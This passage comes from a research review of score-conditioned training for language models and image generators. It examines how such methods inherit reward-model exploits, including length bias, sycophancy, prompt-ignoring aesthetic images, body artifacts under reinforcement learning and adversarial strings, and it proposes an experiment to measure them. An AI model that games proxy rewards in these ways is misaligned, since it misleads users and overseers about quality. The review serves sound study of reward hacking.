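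They also needed a KL penalty to stop the model from writing gibberish, which gets a low toxicity score and so would have counted as a success. This is a clear case of a conditioned method exploiting the score, although it again involved repeated sampling and retraining.

*Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) puts several scores in the prompt, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The method rescales each reward model's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, rounds them to one decimal place and trains a model on the labelled answers. In a test with a single reward model, the answers' scores rose with the requested score.

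This matters because a model whose output doesn't depend on the requested score can't inherit anything through that request. But the plot compares one proxy score with another, so an exploit would look the same as a real improvement. The main comparison with reinforcement learning also uses reward model scores on both axes. The full method adds another complication because it generates new answers to requests for high scores, discards those that fall below a threshold on every reward, and trains on the rest together with selected original examples.

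### How much longer the answers became

Length is easier to study because counting characters requires no judge. In AlpacaFarm, human annotators preferred the longer answer 62% of the time. Dubois and colleagues trained a reward model on these choices. The starting model's answers averaged 278 characters, and using the reward model to select answers produced much longer ones. The published figures include expert iteration but not Quark or binary reward conditioning. Expert iteration is a useful substitute because it applies ordinary supervised training to the winners of best-of-n sampling, so it resembles a return-conditioned model with only a top label.

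| n | Best-of-n sampling | Fine-tuning on the best-of-n answers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 479 characters | 422 characters |
| 16 | 565 | 458 |
| 128 | 680 | 525 |

The fine-tuned models reproduced 61% to 72% of the increase in length. PPO's outputs reached 683 characters after 40 steps, about the same as best-of-128 sampling. Supervised learning can therefore pass on much of a reward model's length bias without using gradients to increase the score. The exact percentages are uncertain because Dubois and colleagues used a higher temperature for best-of-n sampling than for the other methods. A higher temperature makes outputs more varied and may also have affected their length.

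The 58% increase that Abadal Lloret and colleagues found with Quark may understate the effect of conditioning on their reward model, because they removed from the training data any summaries that reached a 64-token limit, partly to control length.

NVIDIA's SteerLM method produced no such growth in its main test. It labels answers with scores from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) collected human ratings of these attributes for about 21,000 answers and trained a 70-billion-parameter reward model to predict them. They used it to label 100,000 conversations, mostly written by other language models, and trained SteerLM on the labeled conversations. They compared SteerLM with PPO, which used the same reward model, and with DPO, which learned directly from the human ratings.

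| Model | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Average length | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7.96 | 1,514 characters | 32.9% | 60.3% |
| DPO | 8.04 | 1,532 | 30.7% | 63.2% |
| PPO | 8.13 | 1,497 | 33.2% | 56.3% |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 1,444 | 31.1% | 59.2% |
| SteerLM 2.0, second round | 8.28 | 1,472 | 29.9% | 59.1% |

GPT-4 models judged the answers on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, while TruthfulQA tests whether a model can pick out true statements. SteerLM improved only on MT-Bench. Wang and colleagues also used MT-Bench to choose which version of each model to keep, so this selection may explain some of the gain. The differences on AlpacaEval are small relative to the standard errors of about 1.4 points.

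One likely reason the answers didn't get longer is that the correlation between helpfulness and length was only 0.08 in the human ratings behind the reward model. The covariance identity for conditioning implies that a trait this weakly related to the score will barely increase. PPO didn't lengthen the answers either, which supports this explanation.

Second, Wang and colleagues requested a verbosity of 2, a complexity of 2 and the maximum for the other three attributes, so the request partly determined the length. A smaller test supports this. When they trained on Open Assistant, a crowdsourced set of conversations, SteerLM increased the average answer length by 48%, from 676 to 1,001 characters. The answers in HelpSteer2 average 1,493 characters and a verbosity rating of 2.0, so a request for 2 should lengthen the short Open Assistant answers and leave answers of about 1,500 characters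 nearly unchanged. Quality also improved, with the length-controlled win rate rising from 13.9% to 20.9%, so the extra text was not just padding.

Wang and colleagues also found that, with HelpSteer2, requesting a score of 2 for complexity and verbosity produced better answers than requesting 4 for all five attributes, as work on the first HelpSteer dataset had done.

SteerLM 2.0 addresses a different weakness, which is that ordinary SteerLM training doesn't check whether the answers have the requested attributes. It samples ten answers to each prompt and uses them to train the model towards

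P(y | a, x) ∝ P(a | x, y) · P(y | x),

where x is the prompt, y the answer and a the requested attributes. This is the conditioning formula with a probability, derived from the reward model, in place of a hard 0 or 1. The procedure brings the model closer to the ideal conditional distribution, including any errors that come from the reward model.

### What changes with the requested score

All the quality ratings so far come from models given one fixed request. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) varied the request in *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs*. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 had scored pairs of answers from 1 to 10. Each pair appears twice in their training data, once with each answer's score as the request. If the answers scored 9 and 8, the first is marked as preferred when the request is 9, and the second when it is 8. They trained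 several open models on these data with DPO, then asked one of them, based on Qwen2-7B, for three different scores and measured its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Model and requested score | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioned, 6 | 25.6% | 18.9% |
| Conditioned, 8 | 28.7% | 25.6% |
| Conditioned, 10 | 31.2% | 27.6% |
| Ordinary DPO, 10 | 24.4% | 20.8% |

Quality rose with the requested score, with no sign of a drop at the highest scores. The gain from 6 to 10 is probably real, but the gain from 8 to 10 could be noise if the standard errors are similar to those in HelpSteer2. The ordinary DPO model did much worse with the same request, so the prompt's wording doesn't explain the result.

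This is the closest of these experiments to a plot of quality against target score, but it can't rule out inherited exploits. GPT-4 supplied the training scores, and a GPT-4 model judged the answers. For example, if both overrate confident answers, the win rate would rise as the model exploited that bias. DPO also differs from the standard recipe because it pushes the model away from the answer that doesn't match the requested score. Three target scores tested on one model are too few to show where quality peaks.

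When the requested score increased from 6 to 8, the raw win rate rose by 6.7 points, while the length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers, rose by 3.1. This suggests that the model wrote longer answers when asked for an 8 than when asked for a 6. Between 8 and 10, the two rates rose by similar amounts.

Across the five models that Zhang and colleagues trained, requesting a 10 had very different effects on length.

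| Base model | Length before training | After ordinary DPO | Conditioned, 10 requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1,503 characters | 1,643 | 2,270 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 1,788 | 1,797 | 1,789 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2,081 | 2,053 | 2,006 |
| Gemma-2-9B-It | 1,572 | 1,464 | 1,872 |
| SPPO (already fine-tuned from Gemma-2-9B-It) | 1,822 | 1,544 | 2,543 |

In three of the five cases, the conditioned model's answers were much longer than those of a model trained with ordinary DPO on the same pairs. All five conditioned models learned from the same scores, so length bias in the scores can't fully explain the longer answers, and the base model also matters.

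The longer answers were also better. Mistral's raw win rate rose by 13.0 points and its length-controlled win rate by 6.3. SPPO's rose by 16.8 and 5.4 points. If the length correction is accurate, about a third to a half of these gains came from something other than length. This is consistent with a model inheriting a length bias without losing quality overall, although some of the extra length may have been useful to readers.

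### The missing experiment

None of these results covers sycophancy, and none shows how length changes with the target score. The quality measurements cover at most three target scores and use a judge closely related to the scorer. The main missing experiment would train a return-conditioned language model once, on fixed data labeled by a preference reward model, and then request the full range of scores. The Decision Transformer test that Gao and colleagues proposed would cover part of this experiment.

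One version of the experiment would work as follows:

1. Draw 64 answers from one language model to each of 20,000 prompts, about 1.28 million in total. In some of the prompts, the user should express a false belief.
2. Score the answers with a reward model that has a known length bias and favours agreement on at least some of those prompts. Rank the answers separately for each prompt and divide the ranking into ten bins. Split the top bin further, so that a user can request the best 1 in 64. That label would still have 20,000 examples.
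3. Train a model on all the labelled answers with the ordinary supervised loss, without drawing new samples.
4. Request every label on 5,000 new prompts. Measure the proxy score, the answer's length, how often the model agrees with false beliefs, and the gold score from people or from a judge unrelated to the reward model.

With 5,000 prompts, the standard error of a win rate would be about 0.7 points, less than half of AlpacaFarm's.

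Researchers first need to check whether the outputs' proxy scores keep rising with the requested score. If they stop rising at the highest requested scores, the model isn't following those requests, so stable output quality would not show that requesting high scores is safe.

To help find the cause, one could draw 64 answers from the base model to each new prompt, score them, and make the same measurements on the answers in each score bin. These answers show what perfect training would produce. If the base model's top-scoring answers are also long and flattering, the scores are the cause. If only the conditioned model's answers are, the cause is how it learned or extrapolated.

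The experiment should train a second return-conditioned model on the same answers, using gold scores as labels. Better answers are sometimes longer, so an increase in length doesn't prove that the model inherited an exploit. A larger increase with proxy labels than with gold labels would be much stronger evidence. The experiment should also run best-of-n sampling and PPO with the same reward model and compare all the methods at equal proxy scores.

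A test for these biases should use a reward model that has a rare exploit as well as common ones. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows why with a calculation on five possible outputs. When the proxy score overrated the most common output, a limited reweighting of the base distribution reduced the average true reward from 0.31 to 0.04. When the proxy overrated two poor outputs that together made up 4% of the base distribution, the same kind of reweighting raised the average true reward to 0.60, while strong selection drove it towards 0.10. The calculation involves no trained return-conditioned model, but it suggests that a test with only common exploits, or only rare ones, could mislead.

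At the speed Coste and colleagues achieved, sampling the training answers and the comparison answers for the new prompts would take only about 90 GPU hours, although larger models would need more. Human ratings would probably cost more than the computing. Researchers could reduce that cost by using a strong judge for most of the answers and asking people to check a sample from every label, including the highest.

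## What happened when image generators were conditioned on scores?

Most of the language experiments used the scorer that supplied the labels, or a similar one, to evaluate their outputs. Image generators can be tested more independently, because an object detector can check whether a picture contains what the prompt describes. The generators described here also learned from a fixed set of scored images, without rounds of sampling and retraining.

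In the largest of these experiments, a generator conditioned on an aesthetic score made images that were more attractive but matched their prompts much less often. But the experimenters also used guidance, a sampling method that exaggerates the difference between requesting a high score and requesting a low one, so conditioning alone may not explain the whole effect.

### Conditioning on how well a caption fits

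Most current image generators are diffusion models or close relatives. During training, a program adds random noise to an image, and a network learns to recover the image from the noisy version and its caption. To make a new image, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. The network can also take a score as input, along with the caption.

*Don't drop your samples! Coherence-aware training benefits Conditional diffusion* (Dufour, Besnier and colleagues, 2024) used a score to deal with web captions that have little to do with their images. Its method, Coherence-Aware Diffusion (CAD), keeps the worst image-caption pairs, which developers usually discard, and labels every pair with a score from a version of CLIP, a network that rates how well a text fits an image. The scores fall into eight equally filled bins, so a request for the top bin has an ideal KL divergence of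 ln 8, or 2.08 nats.

As the requested score rose, the images matched their prompts better and resembled real images more closely, but neither measure was independent of the scorer. CLIP rated the match to the prompt, and a version of the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) that compares CLIP features measured the resemblance to real images.

A second experiment used photographs with deliberately corrupted class labels, such as the wrong breed of dog, and scored each label by a classifier's certainty. Requesting the highest score gave the best FID and the most images of the correct class, while requesting the lowest gave the correct class no more often than chance. Quality did not fall at the highest scores, but this kind of score is hard to exploit because the classifier is rarely confident in a label when the image shows the wrong breed.

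One example suggests that the text-to-image model inherited a bias. The prompt was for a raccoon in an astronaut suit looking out of a window at a starry night. As the requested score fell, the model dropped the window before the raccoon. Dufour and colleagues attribute this to CLIP, which may give less weight to backgrounds than to the main subject. They also say the method's main limitation is that unreliable scores can bias the model.

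### Prettier images that ignore the prompt

*MIRO* (Dufour, Degeorge and colleagues, 2025) replaced the single CLIP score with seven reward models. One predicts how attractive people would find an image, without using the prompt. ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore predict human preferences, another version of CLIP and VQAScore rate how well the image matches the text, and SciScore rates scientific accuracy. Each score again falls into equally filled bins, and the generator receives the bin numbers along with the caption.

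The generators had 0.36 billion parameters each and were trained from scratch on 16 million captioned images. One received no scores, seven received a single score each, one received all seven, and seven more each received all but one. The standard request when generating images was the top bin of every score the generator was trained with.

The most useful test was GenEval, which has 553 prompts and uses an object detector to check the objects and their number, colours and positions. It uses none of the seven reward models. In the instructions published with the code, Dufour and colleagues generate four images per prompt, which implies a standard error of roughly 1 point. Differences between training runs would add to that error.

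| Scores given to the generator | GenEval | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 5.18 | 0.52 |
| Aesthetic only | 33 | 6.65 | 0.00 |
| HPSv2 only | 56 | 5.47 | 0.90 |
| ImageReward only | 57 | 5.31 | 1.04 |
| PickScore only | 57 | 5.16 | 0.76 |
| CLIP only | 57 | 5.04 | 0.73 |
| VQAScore only | 57 | 4.88 | 0.64 |
| SciScore only | 58 | 4.62 | 0.56 |
| All seven | 57 | 6.28 | 1.06 |
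| All except aesthetic | 63 | 5.05 | 1.03 |

The aesthetic-only generator made more mistakes even on easy prompts. When the prompt named a single object, the share of correct images fell from 94% to 74%. Accuracy fell from 49% to 24% on counting and from 68% to 42% on colours. The new images still scored slightly higher on HPSv2 than the baseline's (0.26 against 0.25), and someone who only wanted a decorative picture might prefer them.

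The harm depends on the scorer. Conditioning on any single score other than the aesthetic score raised GenEval by 4 to 6 points, probably because those other reward models take the prompt into account. The aesthetic score was also the exception when one score was left out of the full set of seven. GenEval rose from 57 to 63 without it, but stayed at 57 or fell, to as low as 51, without any one of the others.

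The aesthetic predictor ignores the prompt, but that alone doesn't explain why matching got worse. By the covariance identity for conditioning, requesting attractive images reduces matching only if attractive images tend to match their captions less well. This is plausible for web images, since an artistic photograph may be titled "Solitude" and a dull product photograph may have a literal description. The network could then learn to rely less on the caption when the requested aesthetic score is high, much as CAD learns to ignore captions when the requested coherence is low.

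Dufour and colleagues argue that conditioning on all seven scores prevents reward hacking, meaning the exploitation of a reward model's errors, but their results support a weaker claim. The other six scores made up for most of the damage from the aesthetic score, but including it still lowered the GenEval score by 6 points. The model card, *MIRO (main)*, is more cautious and warns that the reward models reflect their annotators' taste and that conditioning on them "inherits and can sharpen those biases".

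### What guidance adds

The generators in the table used guidance. At each step of removing noise, the network makes one prediction for a high target s⁺ and another for a low target s⁻, normally the top and bottom bins. The sampler then uses

v(s⁺) + ω · [v(s⁺) − v(s⁻)],

where v is the network's prediction and ω is the strength of the guidance. Dufour and colleagues show that this corresponds to sampling from a distribution proportional to

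p(x|s⁺) · [p(s⁺|x) / p(s⁻|x)]^ω.

The prompt is fixed, and x is an image at some stage of the process. The first factor is plain conditioning on the high score. The bracket is the odds that the image will end up in the top bin rather than the bottom one. When ω = 0, only plain conditioning remains. The formula holds at each noise level separately, so the finished images follow it only approximately.

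Suppose two half-finished images are equally likely before any request. The first has a 60% chance of ending in the top bin and a 1% chance of ending in the bottom bin. For the second, the chances are 30% and 3%. Plain conditioning on the top bin makes the first image twice as likely as the second. The odds in the bracket, top bin against bottom bin, are 60 for the first image and 10 for the second. Guidance with ω = 7 therefore multiplies the factor of two by 6⁷, making the first image about 560,000 times as likely as the second.

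Guidance therefore behaves more like the optimum of KL-penalized reinforcement learning than like conditioning on the top bin. It has the same exponential form, with the log odds as the reward, p(x|s⁺) as the starting distribution and 1/ω as the penalty weight β. Like that optimum, guidance has no fixed limit on how much more likely it can make an image, so the quantilizer bound on harm doesn't apply to it.

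In CAD's test with class labels, increasing the guidance strength ω kept raising the share of images that showed the correct class, but FID was best at ω = 1 and then got worse. At ω = 20, all the malamutes had similar poses with their tongues hanging out, and every ice cream was a single white scoop with red filling. *Learn to Guide Your Diffusion Model*, by Galashov, Pokle and colleagues, reports a similar problem with ordinary guidance, in which large weights improve the look of images but often make their distribution less faithful to the one requested.

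For MIRO, Dufour and colleagues plotted six reward scores against guidance strength. The scores were best at strengths of about 5 to 7. The conditioning had too little effect when guidance was very weak, and very strong guidance over-saturated the colours. The curves don't include GenEval, so they can't show how much of the aesthetic-only generator's 19-point fall would remain without guidance.

Ordinary guidance strengthens the caption's influence by contrasting a prediction that uses the caption with one that doesn't. MIRO's formula keeps the caption in both predictions, so for the aesthetic-only generator it would strengthen attractiveness but not the caption's influence. If the baseline used ordinary guidance, part of the 19-point gap could come from this difference. However, the code's instructions describe the low target as passing through the "unconditional branch", which in ordinary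 guidance has no caption. If that branch has no caption in MIRO either, guidance would have strengthened both attractiveness and the caption's influence.

### Turning the aesthetic target up and down

A later experiment avoids comparing different generators by changing the target given to a single one. Dufour and colleagues trained a generator on all seven scores, with half the captions taken from the web and half written by a vision-language model that described each image in detail. They then varied the aesthetic target from 0 to 1 and kept the other six at their maximum.

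The aesthetic score rose steadily with its target, from 3.7 to 6.3. GenEval peaked at 74.9 with an aesthetic target of 0.625 and fell to 67.7 with a target of 1. ImageReward also fell between those two targets, from 1.18 to 1.11, although the requested ImageReward stayed high. A CLIP score from OpenAI that was not used in training peaked at a lower target, 0.375.

This curve, which was missing for language models, shows overoptimization, at least as GenEval measures quality, and every aesthetic target lies within the range of the training data. The height of the peak may be partly due to luck, since Dufour and colleagues chose 0.625 because of its GenEval score, but a fall of 7 points is too large for sampling error to explain.

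The result is also evidence that vague captions are not the whole explanation. Half of this generator's captions were accurate descriptions, but a high aesthetic target still made its images match their prompts less well.

Guidance remains a confounder here. The low target stayed fixed, so raising the aesthetic target also widened the gap between the two predictions, which made guidance push harder towards attractive images. The fall could come from the higher target, the stronger guidance, or both.

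Best-of-n sampling helps separate the effects of selection from those of guidance. Dufour and colleagues generated 128 images for each prompt with every target set to its maximum, then kept the one with the highest aesthetic score. This raised the aesthetic score from 6.28 to 6.81 and lowered GenEval from 68 to 63. Guidance had shaped all 128 images, but choosing among them was pure selection, with a KL divergence of about 3.9 nats. Conditioning on the top 1 in 47 images would give the same divergence.

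So among images of the same prompt, the most attractive matched it less often. A generator that perfectly learned this distribution of images, with their aesthetic scores as labels, would also match its prompts less well when asked for the highest scores, even without guidance. Whether selection helped or hurt depended on the scorer, since GenEval rose from 68 to 75 when Dufour and colleagues selected by ImageReward instead.

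Comparing each loss on GenEval with the aesthetic gain that came with it puts the four results on a common scale.

| Comparison | Gain in aesthetic score | Loss on GenEval | Loss per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic-only generator against no scores | 1.47 | 19 | 13 |
| All seven scores against all except aesthetic | 1.23 | 6 | 5 |
| Aesthetic target of 1 against 0.625 | 1.04 | 7.2 | 7 |
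| Best of 128 by aesthetic score against one image | 0.53 | 5 | 9 |

The rate for pure selection falls in the middle of the range. These rates are rough, because the comparisons start at different aesthetic scores and Dufour and colleagues measured the aesthetic score on a different set of prompts. Still, there is no sign here that conditioning with guidance does much more damage than selection for the same aesthetic gain. Guidance may do damage mainly because it makes larger gains possible.

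A single image from the generator conditioned on all seven scores had a higher aesthetic score, on average, than the best of 128 images from the baseline generator. Guidance probably explains part of this. The training images may explain another part, because a conditioned generator learns to imitate the best of them, whereas best-of-n sampling can only choose among images the baseline makes. Dufour and colleagues had kept images from one of their two sources only if the aesthetic predictor gave them at least 6, while the baseline's images averaged 5.18.

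Anyone could measure the effect of plain conditioning directly, because the aesthetic-only generator is public and the evaluation script takes guidance strength as a setting. Running GenEval without guidance at nine aesthetic targets would require about 20,000 small images. If the GenEval score fell at the highest targets, the cause would have to be the labels or how the generator learned them.

### Artifacts under reinforcement learning

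Reinforcement learning against image rewards also produced a different kind of failure. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) trained Janus-Pro-1B, an open image generator, for about 3,000 steps against four rewards: HPS, a preference model from the same family as MIRO's HPSv2; an object detector; a language model that judges whether the image fits the prompt; and HPS combined with the detector.

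The trade-offs resembled MIRO's. Training on HPS raised the aesthetic scores and lowered the measures of fit to the prompt, while training on the detector or the language model did the reverse. HPS led to vivid, over-saturated images, and the other two led to simple scenes with the object in the centre. Combining HPS with the detector reduced these problems but did not remove them. Under HPS alone, the scores, including HPS itself, began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps.

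All four runs also produced structural artifacts, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why the rewards allowed this, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. Each pair shared a prompt, and only one of its images had artifacts. The aesthetic predictor scored the flawed image higher in 118 pairs, or 58%. HPS was close to chance, scoring the flawed image higher in 94 pairs. ImageReward did better, scoring the flawed image higher in 62 pairs and tying in 7.

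Training with HPS improved the generator overall but left flaws that the reward did not penalize. On WISE, a separate benchmark, the generator's realism rating rose from 0.36 to 0.45, and its consistency with the prompt also improved. Adding a reward that penalizes artifacts raised realism further, to 0.58.

A conditioned generator does not necessarily acquire the same flaws from the same scorer. MIRO's training images come from the web, where bodies with two left arms are rare, so the network sees few of them with high aesthetic labels. Reinforcement learning scores the generator's own images, which already contain such mistakes, and can reinforce the flawed images that score well. Conditioning would be riskier if a developer labeled generated images and trained on them. If the 202 pairs are typical, the aesthetic predictor would put flawed images in the top bin somewhat more often than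 sound ones.

MIRO's results don't establish whether its images contain more artifacts at high targets. GenEval relies on an object detector, which can still count a bicycle with a melted wheel as a bicycle. The detector that Hong and colleagues tested gave both images the same score in 143 of the 202 pairs.

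## Can a conditioned model reach exploits that its training data does not contain?

A perfectly trained return-conditioned model with a fixed dataset should not find exploits missing from its data. The point about duplicated limbs, which are rare in web photographs, is one case of this argument. Real models may still find such exploits because they extrapolate and learn imperfectly, and some also retrain on their own outputs or learn from text that describes how scorers fail.

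### The support argument

Conditioning cannot expand a distribution's support, which is the set of outputs it can produce. It only rescales the probabilities of the answers that meet the condition, so an answer with a base probability of zero stays at zero, no matter how highly the reward model would score it.

In the forum post *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, Sam Marks compares two ways of producing a picture of a cat. Optimizing an image to maximize a classifier's "cat" output produces a jumble of whiskers, ears and fur. A generative model asked for an image captioned "cat" produces a normal-looking cat, because it imitates images with such captions. Marks adds that data from people can reflect preferences that the score leaves out. If the people who recorded the data never knocked over a vase, a model trained on their behaviour is unlikely to do so, even if the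 score rewards it.

A language model gives every possible token some probability, so its support is never literally limited and the argument is about very small probabilities. The string that Kwa and colleagues found for the Starling reward model had a probability of about e^(−1340) under Llama. A perfect conditional model of Llama's outputs, asked for the top one in a million by reward, would make that string at most a million times as likely, or about e^(−1326).

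PPO has the reward model score new outputs throughout training, but a return-conditioned model trained once on fixed data gets no scores for new outputs. Its mistakes may produce outputs unlike any training example, but nothing steers those mistakes towards outputs that the reward model overrates unless the model gets information about such outputs in some other way.

### Causes and correlates of a high score

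A second argument for conditioning is that it affects the model's internals differently from reinforcement learning. The forum post *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"* says that RLHF seems no worse than careful prompting, or than generating 100 outputs and using another model to select the best. Critics in the discussion that followed objected that reinforcement learning amplifies whatever causes a high score, while filtering amplifies whatever correlates with one. Return conditioning is like filtering in this respect.

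If persuasive answers also tend to be true, because the model uses the same knowledge for both, then selecting persuasive answers also favors true ones. But reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, so it might strengthen whatever makes answers persuasive without strengthening what makes them true.

One commenter made this precise with a model that mixes three components. The first contributes an amount a to both truthfulness and persuasiveness, the second contributes b to truthfulness only, and the third contributes c to persuasiveness only. With weights α, β and γ that add up to 1,

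truthfulness T = αa + βb
persuasiveness P = αa + γc.

The score measures only P. If a, b and c are independent and normally distributed, the average truthfulness of the selected answers rises linearly with the requested persuasiveness. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the weights, and if the components stay fixed and there is no KL penalty, it puts all the weight on whichever of a and c has the higher average.

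For example, suppose the weights are equal, each component has a standard deviation of 3, and a, b and c have means of 3, 3 and 6.

| Method | Average persuasiveness | Average truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3 | 2 |
| Conditioning on the top 4% by persuasiveness | about 6 | about 3.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 6 | 0 |

The comparison depends on the averages chosen. If a averages 6 and c averages 3, reinforcement learning favours the component that is both true and persuasive, and it reaches 6 on both truthfulness and persuasiveness. Conditioning at the same persuasiveness gives a truthfulness of about 4.5.

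Replies to the example questioned how far it applies to real training. With a KL penalty, the ideal result of reinforcement learning is also a reweighting of the base model's outputs, so it would keep many of the same correlations. The three-component model can't represent that reweighted distribution, because training can adjust only three numbers. The disagreement is therefore about whether large networks are similarly restricted in practice. The commenter who built the example did not have much confidence in it either, since it can't explain why best-of-n sampling, which doesn't change the weights, also leads to overoptimization.

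The forum post *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* reports a proof that, even with unlimited data, models trained with RLHF or DPO put some weight on spurious features, which merely correlate with what people value. The weight is high when the correlation is strong. The claim that reinforcement learning amplifies only causes is therefore too strong.

Conditioning has a clearer advantage in another example from the discussion. The example has a million equally likely ordinary sentences with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, plus one adversarial sentence that scores 100,000. Conditioning on a score above 99 returns the adversarial sentence about once in 10,000 attempts, and the ordinary sentences it returns average 99.5. For the KL-penalized optimum to return the adversarial sentence that rarely, the penalty weight β would have to be about 22,000, which would raise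 the average score of the ordinary sentences only from 50 to 50.04. Capping all scores at 100 would remove the problem, so the advantage depends on the reward model making enormous, unclipped errors.

### Requests above anything in the data

The support argument assumes that the requested score appears in the data, but people often request higher scores from return-conditioned agents. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) describes the usual practice as setting the initial target above the theoretical maximum return. The conditioning formula is then undefined, because it divides by the probability of reaching the target, which is zero. The agent's behavior therefore depends on how its network extrapolates.

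A model asked for a higher return than its training data contains sometimes falls back on the behaviour that is common in that data. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) tested this on a navigation task where reaching the goal from the start required joining parts of different recorded runs. In an easy version, an agent asked for an unseen return did well because it followed the common behaviour until it reached a place from which recorded runs led to the goal. The hard version added runs that set off in another direction, which became the common behaviour at the start, and the agent did no better than one that imitated the best runs. The agent's earlier success therefore came from following common behaviour, not from the high return it was asked for.

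The quality of the data also matters. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trained agents on three datasets for a simulated walking robot. On the two better datasets, a simple return-conditioned network kept performing well when conditioned on returns beyond those in the data. On the third, where most runs had low returns, performance dropped quickly beyond a certain target return. The network's design mattered too. A Decision Transformer modified to take the return and the state as a single input token followed the target return closely within the range of the data, but its performance deteriorated quickly outside that range.

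An agent can remain stable when asked for extreme returns because it largely ignores the request. In *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, Yang and Zhang (2026) measured how closely several agents followed their targets on nine datasets of simulated walking, running and hopping. They raised the target from the lowest return to the highest in steps of 100, with 30 runs at each target. The Decision Transformer's typical error was 21 points on a normalized scale where an expert scores about 100. On the running task, several agents behaved almost identically regardless of the requested return.

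Yang and Zhang's remedy uses a second network to estimate each action's value, or the return likely to follow from it. During training, they perturb the requested return and penalize the agent if a higher request leads to an action with a lower estimated value. This reduced the average error to 9 points. They also prove that with this training, assuming the data cover every action, the agent's choice approaches the action with the highest estimated value as the request grows without limit.

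That may be what a robot's designer wants. But if the same method used a reward model's estimates to train a language model, requesting an extreme score would amount to maximizing the proxy score. The supervised part of the training would still favour outputs like those in the data, but the support argument would no longer guarantee much. Making a model respond reliably to high targets can reintroduce the optimization that return conditioning was supposed to avoid.

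*Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers a less aggressive remedy. It reports that targets are unreliable where the data are thin or near the edge of the observed range. Its agent proposes several actions using targets near the requested one, estimates the value of each, and takes the action whose estimated value is closest to the request. This rule doesn't maximize value for moderate requests, but it does pick the highest-valued proposal when the request exceeds all the estimates.

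Performance can decline even when the requested reward is within the range of the training data. *Diffusion Model for Data-Driven Black-Box Optimization* (2024) describes a hopping robot whose training runs never earned a reward above 400. When the researchers requested rewards above 320, the actual reward began to fall. They attribute the decline to the growing difference between the requested behaviour and the training data, although guidance may have contributed.

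A related experiment, *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion* (2023), steered the image generator Stable Diffusion towards a target with a separate reward network. Higher targets raised the predicted reward, but widened the gap between predicted and true reward. The steering formula helps to explain why. If y is the target and μ(x) is the reward predicted for image x, the push at each step is

(y − μ(x)) / σ² · ∇μ(x),

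where ∇μ(x) is the direction that raises the predicted reward fastest and σ sets how tightly the result should match the target. When the prediction is 2, a target of 10 pushes four times as hard as a target of 4. This procedure follows the reward network's gradient while making each image, so it is a search for images with high predicted reward, and support in the training data offers little protection.

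Language models that use score bins avoid some of this problem, because there is no label above the top one. A model that reads its target as a number could be asked for 12 out of 10. The agent experiments suggest that it might ignore the excess or produce poor answers. It might also continue a trend, such as writing longer answers than any in its data. It seems much less likely to produce an arbitrary string that the reward model happens to overrate, because no trend in the data leads to such a string.

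### Why luck misleads agents more than language models

Some failures at high targets come from randomness in an agent's environment. Suppose an agent can bank 1 point or gamble on a 1% chance of 10 points, and each option appears in half of the recorded runs. All the runs that earned 10 points came from gambling. An agent asked for 10 points therefore always gambles and earns 0.1 points on average, compared with 0.55 in the recorded runs and 1 for an agent that always banks.

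Russo explains that successful runs result from both their actions and lucky draws from the environment. A model that imitates those runs can copy the actions but not the luck. The lower average return is consistent with Russo's theorem that exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate. If success means earning 10 points, the success rate doubles from 0.5% to 1%. The average return falls because earning 10 points was a poor proxy for a high average return.

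Text generation has no comparable randomness. Adding a given token to a text always produces the same longer text, and a reward model always gives the same finished text the same score. The only randomness comes from the model's own sampling of tokens. A model that accurately copies the distribution of high-scoring answers will therefore get high scores.

Russo's bound on imperfect training shows the difference. The error in the success rate is at most √(MΔ/2), where Δ is the excess loss and M compares how often successful runs visit a situation with how often the success-conditioned model does. Luck makes M larger, because successful runs reach fortunate situations that the model seldom reaches, but for text M is exactly 1.

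Luck again affects the score if the score is not a fixed function of the text. When each label comes from a single annotator, some answers get high labels because their annotator was generous. Requesting a high label partly selects for such answers, and other annotators may not be as generous. A score for a whole conversation also depends on what the user says. If an opening joke delights a few users and annoys most of them, the highest-scoring conversations may nearly all begin with it. A model asked for a top-scoring conversation would then tell every user the joke, even though it annoys most of them.

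A reward model's fixed errors are harder to detect than luck. Luck tends to disappear when an agent tries again, so the agent's actual return exposes the mistake. But a reward model that overrates a padded answer will overrate it every time, so checking the output with the same reward model appears to confirm that the request worked.

### When a high label stands for one simple feature

A conditional model that learns imperfectly may connect its labels to whichever difference between good and bad answers is easiest to detect. Cruz et al. (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning of Language Models Is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, tested for a similar tendency in reinforcement learning. Following earlier work on supervised fine-tuning, they examined whether a fine-tuned language model relies more on features that were easier to extract after pretraining, and found statistically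 significant correlations in synthetic and natural language tasks. They did not test score labels, but there is no obvious reason why the tendency would not apply to them.

Length is a likely candidate because a network can reproduce the typical length of a high-scoring answer without understanding the subject, whereas writing a correct proof takes mathematical skill. A small model trained on a larger model's best answers might therefore learn their headings and length but not their accuracy.

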